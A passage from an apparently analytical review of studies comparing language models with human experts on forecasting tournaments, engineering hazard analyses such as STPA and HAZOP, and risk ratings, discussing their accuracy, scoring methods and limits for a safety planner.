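Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions at the same time. The bots are programs that forecast by calling one or more language models, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from them. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten leading bots answered 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

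Metaculus scores the teams with logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means the bot team and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. According to Metaculus, the bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. If the professionals gave an 80% probability to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 means they gave it 79%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following round. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant.

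Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring round, and four did in the summer. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the top ten, the team's score fell to −12.08. A planner who polls as many models as possible, without checking which ones perform well, could also lose accuracy.

An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone, on 5 September 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that no AI had won before, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the outcome and the longer they stayed close. One question was whether at least five people who had not been passengers would fall ill in a hantavirus outbreak linked to the ship MV Hondius. That is much closer to a public health officer's work than a question about a stock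 market listing.

The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. But the change is large enough to have altered opinions. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that enters these contests.

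A planner who types a question into a chat window doesn't get the systems that did best. Cassi's program generates sub-questions, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Metaculus also enters simpler bots that all use one standard prompt. Only one of these, built on GPT-5.1 with a news search, made the top 20 in spring 2026, and it finished outside the top ten. A winning system can still be inexpensive to build. Jeffrey Liang estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the Cup winner. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from a commercial AI service costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

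### Disease forecasts when conditions changed

Forecasts of familiar diseases can fail when a new variant appears or a government changes its policy. Lauren Gardner, who created the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 dashboard, says forecasters were "terrible" at predicting the outcomes of such changes during the pandemic because their models couldn't use the relevant information.

She and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Duke built PandemicLLM (2025) to use that information. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence reimagines infectious disease forecasting*, which passes on the Johns Hopkins announcement, reports that the tool outperforms the best existing methods. A developer's announcement is weak evidence of how large the improvement is when conditions change. COVID-19 was also thoroughly documented by 2025, so forecasting it successfully would not show that the tool could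 forecast the first weeks of an unknown disease.

In *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover far more diseases with a simpler method. They trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on monthly reports of 79 diseases in China and the United States to predict the counts. They compared it with six statistical and machine-learning methods on later months left out of all the training data. The test for China covered the 40 months from November 2021 to February 2025.

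The language model had a better average rank than all six alternatives, but the difference was statistically significant against only one, a machine-learning method called XGBoost. For blood-borne diseases such as hepatitis B, the language model's typical error was about twice that of the best alternative. Overall, it was roughly as good as methods that are simpler to run.

The test period includes January 2023, when China downgraded its management of COVID-19. Wu and colleagues compared the months before and after that date, and the language model kept its lead in average rank in both periods. Rank only compares the methods with one another and would stay the same if every method's error doubled, so this lead doesn't show that the model's forecasts stayed accurate. For diseases that pass from animals to people, one of the groups where the language model did best against the other methods,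 its median error was still 67% of the true monthly count.

The model was also given no information showing that conditions had changed, such as news, policy announcements or genetic data on variants. Its input for each month was a short sentence giving the date, the disease and whether to predict cases or deaths. The study used the language model as a curve-fitting tool, so the result is a poor measure of how well a model reasons about an outbreak from written evidence.

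The choice of diseases also limits the study. The researchers excluded diseases that had emerged recently, had too little history, or had frequent, extreme outbreaks, because the methods could not produce stable estimates for them. This was reasonable for comparing seven methods, but it removed the diseases an emergency planner would most want to ask about.

To check for contamination, they asked the model, before any extra training, for the counts in the test months. Its median error was more than a million cases or deaths a month, so it hadn't memorised the answers. The check also shows how badly a small model can do when simply asked for a number.

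### Why rare disasters barely affect the score

Forecasting tournaments work because they have many questions that are resolved soon. A catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 years provides neither quick results nor many cases, and the scoring rules barely penalize mistakes in forecasting it.

If the true chance of a smoke accident at the school this year is 1 in 10,000 and a model puts it at 1 in 100, the error worsens the model's Brier score by an average of (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025 was 0.02, 200 times as large. A model could therefore overstate every rare risk a hundredfold and still rank first if it did well on ordinary questions.

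Some techniques that help in tournaments could make such mistakes more likely. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 38% of prize-winning bots in the autumn of 2025 capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum, and that those that did tended to score higher. The cap limits the damage to a bot's score when a confident forecast is wrong, but a bot with a minimum of 1% cannot give a forecast of 1 in 10,000.

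Precedents also help. About a third of the winners looked up similar questions that had already been settled, while none of the other bots in the survey did. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put "extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions about the next four months, but a threat with no accident record has few precedents, and the status quo is always that nothing has happened yet.

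A forecasting score also doesn't measure whether the model would have thought of the event. Someone had already identified the hantavirus outbreak and written a precise question about it. The laboratory benchmark tests whether models notice hazards, but only hazards that its experts already knew. A model could do well on both tests and still miss the explosion caused by the smoke detector that switches off the fans.

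A model that forecasts well over several months has still shown that it can find recent information and weigh it sensibly, and an assessor needs both skills. Besides checking the model against the fire rates of older cells, the officer could ask it to forecast future events, such as whether a regulator will recall this type of cell within six months or whether any site that uses it will report a fire.

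Human forecasters face the same limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 exercise in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute could score them on only 38 near-term questions, which had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on those questions, but nobody can yet tell which group estimated the long-term risks more accurately.

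## Hazard lists by language models compared with engineers' analyses

There is no answer key for a battery site that hasn't been built, as there was for the laboratory benchmark, so several research teams have asked engineers to judge a model's hazard analysis item by item. An item may be correct and useful, correct but useless (such as a reminder that monitoring is important), or wrong. Counting the hazards the model missed requires a reference analysis that engineers prepared without the model, and several of the studies had none.

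### How much of the output was correct

Diemert and Weber made three versions of their water heater, adding valves and then a second feedback loop. They labelled every word of the 78 answers ChatGPT gave in January 2023. Fifty answers contained something useful and 46 contained something wrong, so at least 18 contained both.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a picture of the control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe action or a hazard could arise. People familiar with STPA then applied the same three labels to whole items rather than words.

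| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater, simplest version (words) | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Water heater, middle version (words) | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Water heater, most complex version (words) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Aircraft brakes, unsafe control actions (items) | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Aircraft brakes, loss scenarios (items) | 98% | 2% | 0% |

The 98% figure is doubtful. The hazards in the prompt came from a chapter of the *STPA Handbook*, the method's standard manual, and some belonged to other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 loss scenarios to these hazards, including a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful, although none helps analyse an aircraft's brakes. Excluding them leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50. The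 78% for unsafe control actions is more believable because all of those actions concerned the brakes.

In a study dated between these two, Charalampidou and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 on STPA, with middling results. According to Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it produced. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that the earlier prompts supplied one control action at a time, while theirs gave the model a diagram of the whole system. The diagram may well have helped, but the model, the system and the reviewers also changed, so it is unclear from these studies how much of the improvement came from it.

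### A wrong entry and its correction

An STPA entry for an unsafe control action names the controller, the way in which the action is unsafe, the action itself, the context and the resulting hazard. For the most complex water heater, one of Diemert and Weber's candidate entries was:

- Controller: the heater's control unit
- Type: too early
- Action: open the inflow valve
- Hazard: water leaves the tank at more than 90 degrees

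ChatGPT correctly answered that this could not happen. It explained that the heater and the surrounding air primarily determine the water's temperature, but wrongly added that the inflow valve controls only the rate of flow. The incoming water is cooler than the water in the tank, so it also lowers the temperature. A correct entry would read, "Not hazardous, because opening the valve early lets in cooler water."

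The verdict is the same, but the reason matters for the next entry. Suppose the controller fails to open the inflow valve while the heater is on. No cool water enters, the heater keeps warming the remaining water, and the outflow could exceed 90 degrees. ChatGPT's mistaken reasoning that the valve has no effect on temperature would imply that this failure is harmless too. A reviewer who checked only the yes or no would have approved the first answer and might then have dismissed a real hazard.

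Diemert and Weber found even the wrong explanations worth reading, because checking them led to further ideas about the heater. But both were experienced users of STPA. Someone who didn't know how the inflow affects the tank would have had no reason to question an explanation that got this wrong.

### What unaided models left out

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023; journal publication 2025), Qi, Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to apply STPA to automatic emergency braking in cars and to a system that adjusts home electricity use to what the grid can supply. Human experts had already published analyses of both systems, which gave the researchers reference lists to compare with ChatGPT's.

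The experts listed four unsafe actions for the command to brake: not braking, braking when there is no risk of a collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time. ChatGPT missed needless braking and braking for the wrong length of time when the researchers asked for the whole analysis in one request. Needless braking is a serious omission because it can make the safety system itself cause a crash, with the car behind running into the braking car.

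The researchers then led ChatGPT through STPA one step at a time without correcting its answers. When they asked specifically about the braking module, needless braking appeared on the list. Qi and colleagues report that this version covered everything the experts had found and more. The answer they print doesn't quite support that, because it includes late, needless, excessive and insufficient braking but not the case in which the brakes never come on.

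They give several reasons for the gaps. ChatGPT's description of the braking system left out the driver and the car's surroundings, and nobody was there to correct it, so later steps worked from an incomplete description. Rewording a question, or repeating it verbatim, changed the number of hazards, so an analyst needs to know which run and model version produced each entry. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found a mix-up of model versions among the hazards.

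Other tests of unaided models had similar results. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method for tracing how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely.

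The most ambitious request was for a complete HAZOP worksheet, the table in which a team normally records its answers. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same prompt and the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with an expert's worksheet.

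All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can resemble an expert's in wording and still be wrong about the plant. For example, the expert might write "no flow: pump fails, cells overheat, temperature alarm" for the battery site's coolant loop, and the model might write "no flow: pump fails, cells overheat, pressure alarm". Most of the words match, but the loop has no pressure alarm, so the model's row lists a safeguard that doesn't exist.

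Gemini wrote the most scenarios of the four models, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate of the four, fewer than 13 of these would be valid, and an engineer would have to find them among more than 20 others. The cheapest worksheet cost $0.011, so almost all the expense of using one would be the engineer's time.

The safeguards were also mostly procedures, such as instructions and checks, rather than equipment. For the coolant loop, that would mean telling staff to inspect the pump every week instead of installing a second pump. Procedures depend on people remembering to follow them, so engineers usually prefer a physical safeguard where one is practical.

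### Dividing the work between engineers and the model

In Qi and colleagues' third arrangement, experts revised every answer and based the next question on the revision. This arrangement took the most time and skill of the three and produced the fullest lists for both systems.

The experts contributed most by describing the system. When asked for the electricity system's control structure, ChatGPT gave a generic loop of controllers, sensors and switches. The experts replaced it with a description of which signals each component sends to which others. The final list then included commands sent to the wrong location, commands without proper authorisation and failure to coordinate with other systems. None of these is among the six unsafe actions in the reference list for that command.

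For emergency braking, the experts added the case in which the brakes never come on. But their revised list omits ChatGPT's suggestion that the brakes might stay on after the danger had passed, which is close to "braking too long" on the reference list. Qi and colleagues counted that reference item as covered by an entry about braking with too much or too little force, although they say the team could still add duration when it consolidated the step.

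They conclude that ChatGPT, with careful design, "may outperform human experts". But they compared a new team of experts using ChatGPT with an older team's published list. A second team might have found more hazards without ChatGPT, just by taking another look. A fairer comparison would give two similar teams the same number of hours and let only one use the model.

The combination can only beat the experts if the model finds hazards that they miss. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which engineers would find 70 and a model 40. If the model is as likely to find the hazards the engineers missed as any others, the combined share is:

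1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.82

If a model lists 40 hazards and engineers list 70, the model may have added 12 that the engineers missed, or none if all 40 are already on their list. The second case is a real possibility for a familiar system, since the model and the engineers will have learned from the same accidents.

Siddique argues that the order of work also matters. Engineers who read a model's list first may search only for the kinds of hazards it contains, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt a hazard they found themselves because the list lacks it. He proposes that engineers and the model work separately before a lead analyst merges the results, or that engineers finish their own list and then ask the model for gaps. His argument is theoretical, and he estimated rather than measured that engineers would spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking. In the study by Qi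 and colleagues, the experts read ChatGPT's answer before writing their own, which could have narrowed their search if Siddique is right.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues divided the work by stage. People defined the losses and hazards and drew the control diagram. The model then wrote out the unsafe actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer reviewed and added to them. These later stages produce the most items. By the researchers' count, a small system with 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios.

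People make mistakes in work this repetitive, and a model may catch some of them. In a separate test, GPT-4o judged which hazards could lead to which losses in examples from the handbook. It linked unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with injury to a patient or non-patient, a link missing from the handbook. For the radiation therapy example, it found every link in the handbook, but only half of the links it suggested were in the handbook.

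The wording of the request affects the balance between missing and wrong items. Qi and colleagues took 38 control actions from the electricity system and asked about each in three ways: plainly, with general advice on writing prompts, and with a template that spelled out the parts of an STPA entry. Compared with the general prompt, the template raised the share of correct items by about 6 percentage points but produced 1.5 fewer correct items per control action. For a novel threat, the general prompt's longer list is probably the better starting point, because an engineer can delete a wrong entry but may never think of a missing one.

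The system's complexity had no significant effect in this test, but the simplest group contained only five control actions, too few to rule out a large difference. The answers about the water heater, by contrast, had become much worse as the heater became more complicated.

### Knowing the plant but not the method

A model can have accurate information about a system and still analyse it incorrectly. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.1 on human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make a mistake during an accident. The model first wrote two versions of an accident in which a tube breaks inside a nuclear plant's steam generator, the harder one with additional equipment failures and fewer staff on duty. It then analysed the operators' tasks using IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method, and two experts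 in that method reviewed the analysis.

The accidents were technically coherent, with realistic procedures and instrument readings, although the researchers had supplied no plant documents. But some details may not belong together, such as the pressure that starts emergency cooling and the pressure that shuts the main steam line, which may come from different plant designs.

The analysis had more serious faults. It skipped the method's opening steps, which are to write an account of the operation, set out a timeline and break down the operators' tasks. It also listed too many possible operator failures. Cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure were separate entries, but the experts said that analysts usually treat them as one task because each affects the other. Two more entries were already part of that task, so the list should have had three failures instead of six. Analysts later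 assign each failure a probability, so they could count the same mistake several times.

Other errors came from mixing methods. The model assessed "teamwork", while IDHEAS-ECA covers coordination between separate teams, which this accident typically doesn't require. It described some working conditions as having a positive effect, though the method allows only neutral or negative effects. It also named the "dominant" ways of failing before anyone had calculated a probability.

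One expert wrote that the six failures were "not incorrect" but at the wrong level of detail, and none of the experts called them false. A plant operator might therefore have objected to little, but Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that such an analysis would be unsuitable for submission to a regulator. The study had no independent reference analysis, and the model had also written the accident scenarios, so the study could not show whether the model would have missed something in a real accident.

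### Whether steering the model takes an analyst's skill

John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, objected to the whole approach because someone who has to correct the model until its analysis is right may need to know the right analysis already. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, uploaded the handbook to the newest ChatGPT and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite.

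In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a satellite entering an orbit from which it can't recover. ChatGPT instead listed component failures, starting with a malfunction of the thermal control system. When prompted to follow the handbook's wording, it put the word "satellite" in front of more component failures and described them as compliant. After 22 prompts and two hours, it had produced two acceptable hazards, compared with three in earlier human analyses.

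Thomas estimates that a motivated beginner needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and 10 to 20 minutes to apply it, followed by a similar time for an expert's review. A beginner who understands one correction also tends to fix related mistakes, while ChatGPT changed only what he pointed out. He worried most that ChatGPT's incorrect hazards would look reasonable to a team without training, which might believe it had completed an STPA.

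His small test used one system and deliberately simple prompts, and it covered only the first step of STPA, in which the analyst decides what counts as a loss and a hazard. The times for human beginners are typical figures rather than measurements from a parallel trial.

Later results support him on that step, which the more successful aircraft study left to people. Claude Opus 4.1, a newer model using a different method, also produced plausible entries at the wrong level, and it took experts in the method to notice. Unlike ChatGPT, Claude did not have access to the method's manual. Qi and colleagues likewise judged that the best of their three arrangements demanded the most skill.

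The objection is weaker for the long lists produced later in the analysis. After people had defined the hazards and drawn a diagram of the brake system, GPT-4o listed 50 unsafe control actions. Of these, 45 were correct, though six of the 45 were useless. An engineer can probably strike out the 11 poor entries faster than write 39 good ones, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not time either task. At least 63% of the scenarios in the HAZOP worksheets were invalid, so reviewing them could easily take longer than starting from scratch.

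Noticing a missing entry also takes more skill than rejecting a wrong one. To reject the claim that the inflow valve has no effect on temperature, a reviewer needs to understand only that valve. To notice that a list omits the explosion caused by switching off the fans, the reviewer has to search for hazards much as an analyst would. A direct test of the objection would compare how many hazards beginners miss when using a current model with how many experts miss without one, but none of these studies did that.

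### Mostly textbook systems

Most of the tested systems were familiar. Diemert and Weber chose a water heater partly because it can be described in ordinary words. The reference analyses for emergency braking and the electricity system were published in 2021 and 2018, respectively. The aircraft brake example came from the handbook, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen it in training. A broken steam generator tube is a standard accident in the nuclear industry, which has written procedures for it.

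Familiarity with published analyses did not always help. Thomas noticed that ChatGPT seemed to assemble phrases from published examples of STPA, including 20-year-old papers that break the handbook's current rules. On a system with no published analyses, a model would have neither good nor bad examples to draw on. Qi and colleagues expected models to help mainly with generally known risks that an analyst overlooks. They left it to human analysts to study, case by case, risks too new to be general knowledge.

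A HAZOP of a portable water production system is somewhat closer to an unfamiliar case, because the system's surroundings change with each deployment. Water purification is a well-documented process, though, even if this particular machine is not. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, combined worked examples with prompts that split the task into steps. Experts on the system reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The paper presents the model as an aid in the early stages of a HAZOP but advises caution.

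The largest test with recent models used hazard analyses from car-industry projects instead of published examples, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases and tested nine models on 1,000 of them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In every case, a car's drivetrain produced force that nobody had requested, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby varied. After seeing three similar cases that engineers had completed, the models had to describe the hazardous event, its physical consequence and who was at risk.

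Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the engineers' text. When the models answered directly, all nine scored at least 0.95 for identifying the people at risk. Several scored lower when told to write out their reasoning first, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 0.970 to 0.680. For the chain of causes leading to the hazardous event, none scored above 0.200, which corresponds to about 1.8 on the judge's five-point scale. Wu and colleagues nonetheless write that the models generally do well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. They report that the main fault was leaving out important details of the situation. For example, a model might write that the car could accelerate into a pedestrian but omit that the car was waiting on a slope at a crossing.

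The low score may partly reflect a strict judge. The judge's scores correlated well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs, but scores can correlate well and still all be too low. The judge also compared each answer with a single reference, so it could have marked down a valid chain of causes that differed from the engineers'. The score is therefore better evidence that the models' accounts differed from the engineers' than that most of them were wrong.

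Even in this test, every question included the malfunction, so the models only had to explain a failure that engineers had already identified. With the new battery cells, the safety officer first has to find out how they might fail.

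## Risk ratings by language models compared with experts' ratings

After a safety officer lists what could go wrong at a battery site, someone has to decide which risks to deal with first. Many organisations give each risk a single score, often from 0 to 10, that combines likelihood and severity. Researchers can't check such a score against a count of accidents, as they could in principle with a probability, so they compare a model's scores with experts' scores. The result depends heavily on how they define agreement.

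### Order, level and chance

Suppose an engineer and two models score five risks at the site, and the council requires action on any risk that scores 7 or more. The figures are invented.

| Risk | Engineer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke reaches the school | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Explosion in a closed container | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Coolant leak | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Electric shock to a technician | 3 | 1 | 5 |
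| Noise from the fans | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **Average** | **4.4** | **2.4** | **4.4** |

Model A ranks the risks in the same order as the engineer but scores each one 2 points lower. That does no harm if the council only wants to know what to fix first, but if it acts on scores of 7 or more, it would do nothing based on these scores. Model B matches the engineer's average score but reverses the order, so the council would deal with the fan noise and ignore the smoke.

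Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. Pearson's correlation between Model A's scores and the engineer's is 1, because a constant gap between the two sets doesn't affect it. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks, is also 1.

Counting matching decisions can mislead in a different way. The engineer and Model A agree on four of the five risks, or 80%, since both would leave those four alone. But anyone who answered "no action" every time would also score 80%, without looking at the site. Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure, allows for this:

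kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each assessor gives each answer. Here it is 80%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. With Gwet's coefficient, another measure, the chance agreement is much lower when nearly every item gets the same answer, and the result for the same five decisions is about 0.76. A published agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

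### Scoring a supplier's answers

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, compared the scores that people and models gave to an invented supplier with access to a client's network. They wrote 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices, and the supplier's answers. They made the answers mostly reassuring, with some admitted weaknesses, as real suppliers' answers tend to be.

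Fifty people and five models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1) scored the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The people averaged 3.60 and the models 1.94. ChatGPT came closest to the people, at 2.92, and DeepSeek was lowest, at 1.50. The table shows five of the 18 scenarios.

| Supplier's answer | People | Models | Rank among people | Rank among models |
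|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software inventory covers about 85% | 5.50 | 4.26 | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly scans for vulnerabilities | 4.50 | 2.58 | 2 | 4 |
| Security training once a year | 3.80 | 3.52 | joint 4 | 2 |
| Hardware inventory covers about 98% | 3.70 | 1.18 | joint 6 | 17 |
| User accounts listed and updated automatically | 2.90 | 1.10 | 18 | 18 |

Pinto and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.81 and conclude that the models follow the same trend as people. Ranking the published averages gives a lower Spearman correlation of about 0.67, so people and models agreed less well on the order of the risks. They had the same five scenarios at the top, but for the other 13 the correlation was about 0.16. People's averages for those 13 all fell between 2.9 and 3.7, so chance may explain much of their order. These models could pick out the worst few scenarios, but their ranking of the rest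 is of little use.

The difference in level would matter to any company that uses a cut-off. If the client investigated every answer with an average rating of 3 or more, it would investigate 17 of the 18 using the people's ratings, but three using the models'. Adding the average gap of 1.66 to every model score wouldn't fix this, because the gap ranged from 0.28 for staff training to 2.52 for the hardware inventory. Pinto and colleagues suggest that people treated incomplete coverage as more serious than the models did.

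The paper also concludes that the models underestimated the risk, but an invented supplier has no true level of risk against which to check the ratings. The instructions didn't say what a 4 or a 7 should mean, so some of the gap may come from differences in how people and models use the scale. The paper calls all 50 participants experts, but only 21 worked in information security. Most of the others worked in other areas of technology.

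The gap did widen with seniority, which is some reason to take it seriously. The 32 participants in senior or expert posts averaged 3.87, and the others averaged 3.12. ChatGPT's scores did not differ significantly from those of the less senior group, although the paper's text says every model's scores did.

### Choosing categories instead of scores

In *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs* (Unal and Celiktas, 2026), the model reads a report of a software flaw and a description of the organisation. It then picks a category for each factor on a fixed list, such as whether a patch exists. Ordinary software, not the model, converts the categories into a score.

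The weights came from 101 cybersecurity professionals, who ranked 19 factors affecting likelihood and 12 affecting impact. The factor in place k out of M receives the weight:

weight = (1/M) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/M)

With only three factors, the weights would be 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Each category has a severity between 0 and 1, based mainly on the professionals' ratings. The software multiplies each severity by its factor's weight, adds up the results separately for likelihood and impact, averages the two sums, and multiplies by 10 to get the final score.

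This arithmetic limits how much a mistake can change the final score. The factor with the largest weight, loss of confidentiality, counts for 0.2586 on the impact side, so even the worst possible error on it would move the final score by only about 1.3 points out of 10.

Ten senior analysts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash assessed 15 scenarios. GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the analysts' median, compared with 0.94 and 0.85 for Gemini's. The models' scores were also close in size to the analysts', with average differences of 0.60 points for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini. The models took under four seconds per case, while the analysts took about six minutes.

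However, the analysts had to use the scheme too, and Unal and Celiktas told them not to give intuitive scores. The models and the analysts therefore used the same factors, weights and formula, and could differ only in the categories they chose. The study mainly tests whether a model extracts the same facts from a report as an analyst does. It is much weaker evidence that the model would judge the risk as an analyst would without the scheme. Unal and Celiktas did not test the models without the scheme, so its benefit is unknown. Twelve of the scenarios also recreated well-documented incidents, such as the Colonial Pipeline attack, which the models could have learned about in training.

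The scheme's designers also influence how high the scores are, in this case by telling the models to choose the more severe category whenever the information was ambiguous. Gemini's scores averaged 0.56 points above the analysts' median, but GPT-4o's still averaged 0.15 points below it.

One of three additional test cases involved a threat that didn't fit the usual pattern. A backup server had a severe software flaw, but it was physically disconnected and locked in a vault. Unal and Celiktas had added rules for such cases. Without these rules, both models still gave scores in the critical range, around 8.6. The rules lowered the scores to between 3.6 and 5.4, but on the 15 main scenarios they moved both models' scores further from the analysts'.

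The special rule for disconnected machines worked because someone had anticipated them. A scoring scheme for battery sites written when the older cells were in use, whose gas rises, might have no factor for gas that collects at ground level. A model using that scheme would then have nowhere to record the heavier gas, even if the test report described it.

### Scores that were too high, and texts that pleased the models

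Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2024), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, found problems in the other direction with an older model. In November 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to assess products including hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. The model had to fill in a failure mode and effects analysis, a table that lists the ways a product can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number.

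Thirteen product safety professionals provided 24 reviews. They rated the list of failures good or better for completeness in 79% of reviews, but rated the scores only poor or fair in about 70% of reviews for likelihood, 65% for detection and 54% for severity. One reviewer wrote that the numbers "seem too severe and too common". Another noticed that almost every hazard was rated likely and hard to detect. If those two scores hardly vary, the priority number, which is the product of all three scores, depends almost entirely on severity.

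Although other complaints were about high scores, one reviewer objected that poor drainage in a dehumidifier, which could flood a house, received only a 5 for severity. The professionals graded ChatGPT's scores instead of producing their own, so the study doesn't measure how far the two would have differed. It covers a 2023 model, but it is evidence against assuming that models always score risks lower than people do.

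The difference might be related to what the models were given. Pinto and colleagues gave their models a supplier's favourable account of itself, while ChatGPT had to produce its own list of ways a hammer could hurt someone. Models may rate risk too low when they are given well-written, reassuring text.

Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, found something similar when models judged 101 health messages about antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections. Three experts had already scored the messages from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, including reliability, persuasiveness and how much the message would help against resistance. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the same messages.

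The median total was 16 out of 25 for the experts, 18 for Claude and Gemini, and 19 for ChatGPT. The experts gave the lowest possible score, 1, in 59 of their 505 ratings. ChatGPT gave it seven times, and Claude and Gemini never did. All three models gave especially high scores, compared with the experts, for how much a message would help against resistance. But Claude and Gemini scored the quality of the information lower than the experts did.

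These ratings were of messages, not hazards, so they are only indirect evidence about risk scores. The battery site's officer could easily test for the same problem by having the model score the site once from the manufacturer's brochure and once from a plain list of the same facts. Any difference must come from the wording or from chance, and repeating each request would help to tell which.

### Where five models ranked the loss of skill

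Specialists and models can also rank different risks first. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked models from five companies for the ten most important risks of using AI in procedures on the lungs and airways, such as guiding an instrument to a suspected tumour. They ran the test in August 2026 with models including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

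Each model's top two risks were either errors by the AI itself, such as a wrong diagnosis or a misplaced instrument, or automation bias. All five models listed the loss of doctors' skills through relying on AI, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 118 specialists rated this loss of skill the top priority for research, with 89% agreement.

The two studies don't support the conclusion that the models identified the right risks but ranked them in the wrong order. The survey was about loss of skill from the start, so the specialists never produced a general list of risks to compare with the models' lists. A top research priority also isn't necessarily the greatest danger, since people may want research on something because they know little about it. Marchi and Corbetta describe the comparison as narrative and warn against reading it as proof that models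 underrate loss of skill.

A language model's ranking of risks probably reflects how much people have written about each one. Doctors who train others may notice a loss of skill before much about it appears in print, so models might rate that risk lower than doctors do. Five models agreeing on the top two risks is also weaker evidence than five doctors agreeing after working in different hospitals, because the models probably draw on much of the same writing.

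The models can also help by drawing on the literature. Only 38% of the specialists surveyed had already heard of automation bias, although 81% considered it relevant after reading a definition. Every model's output mentioned it without prompting.

### When the experts disagree

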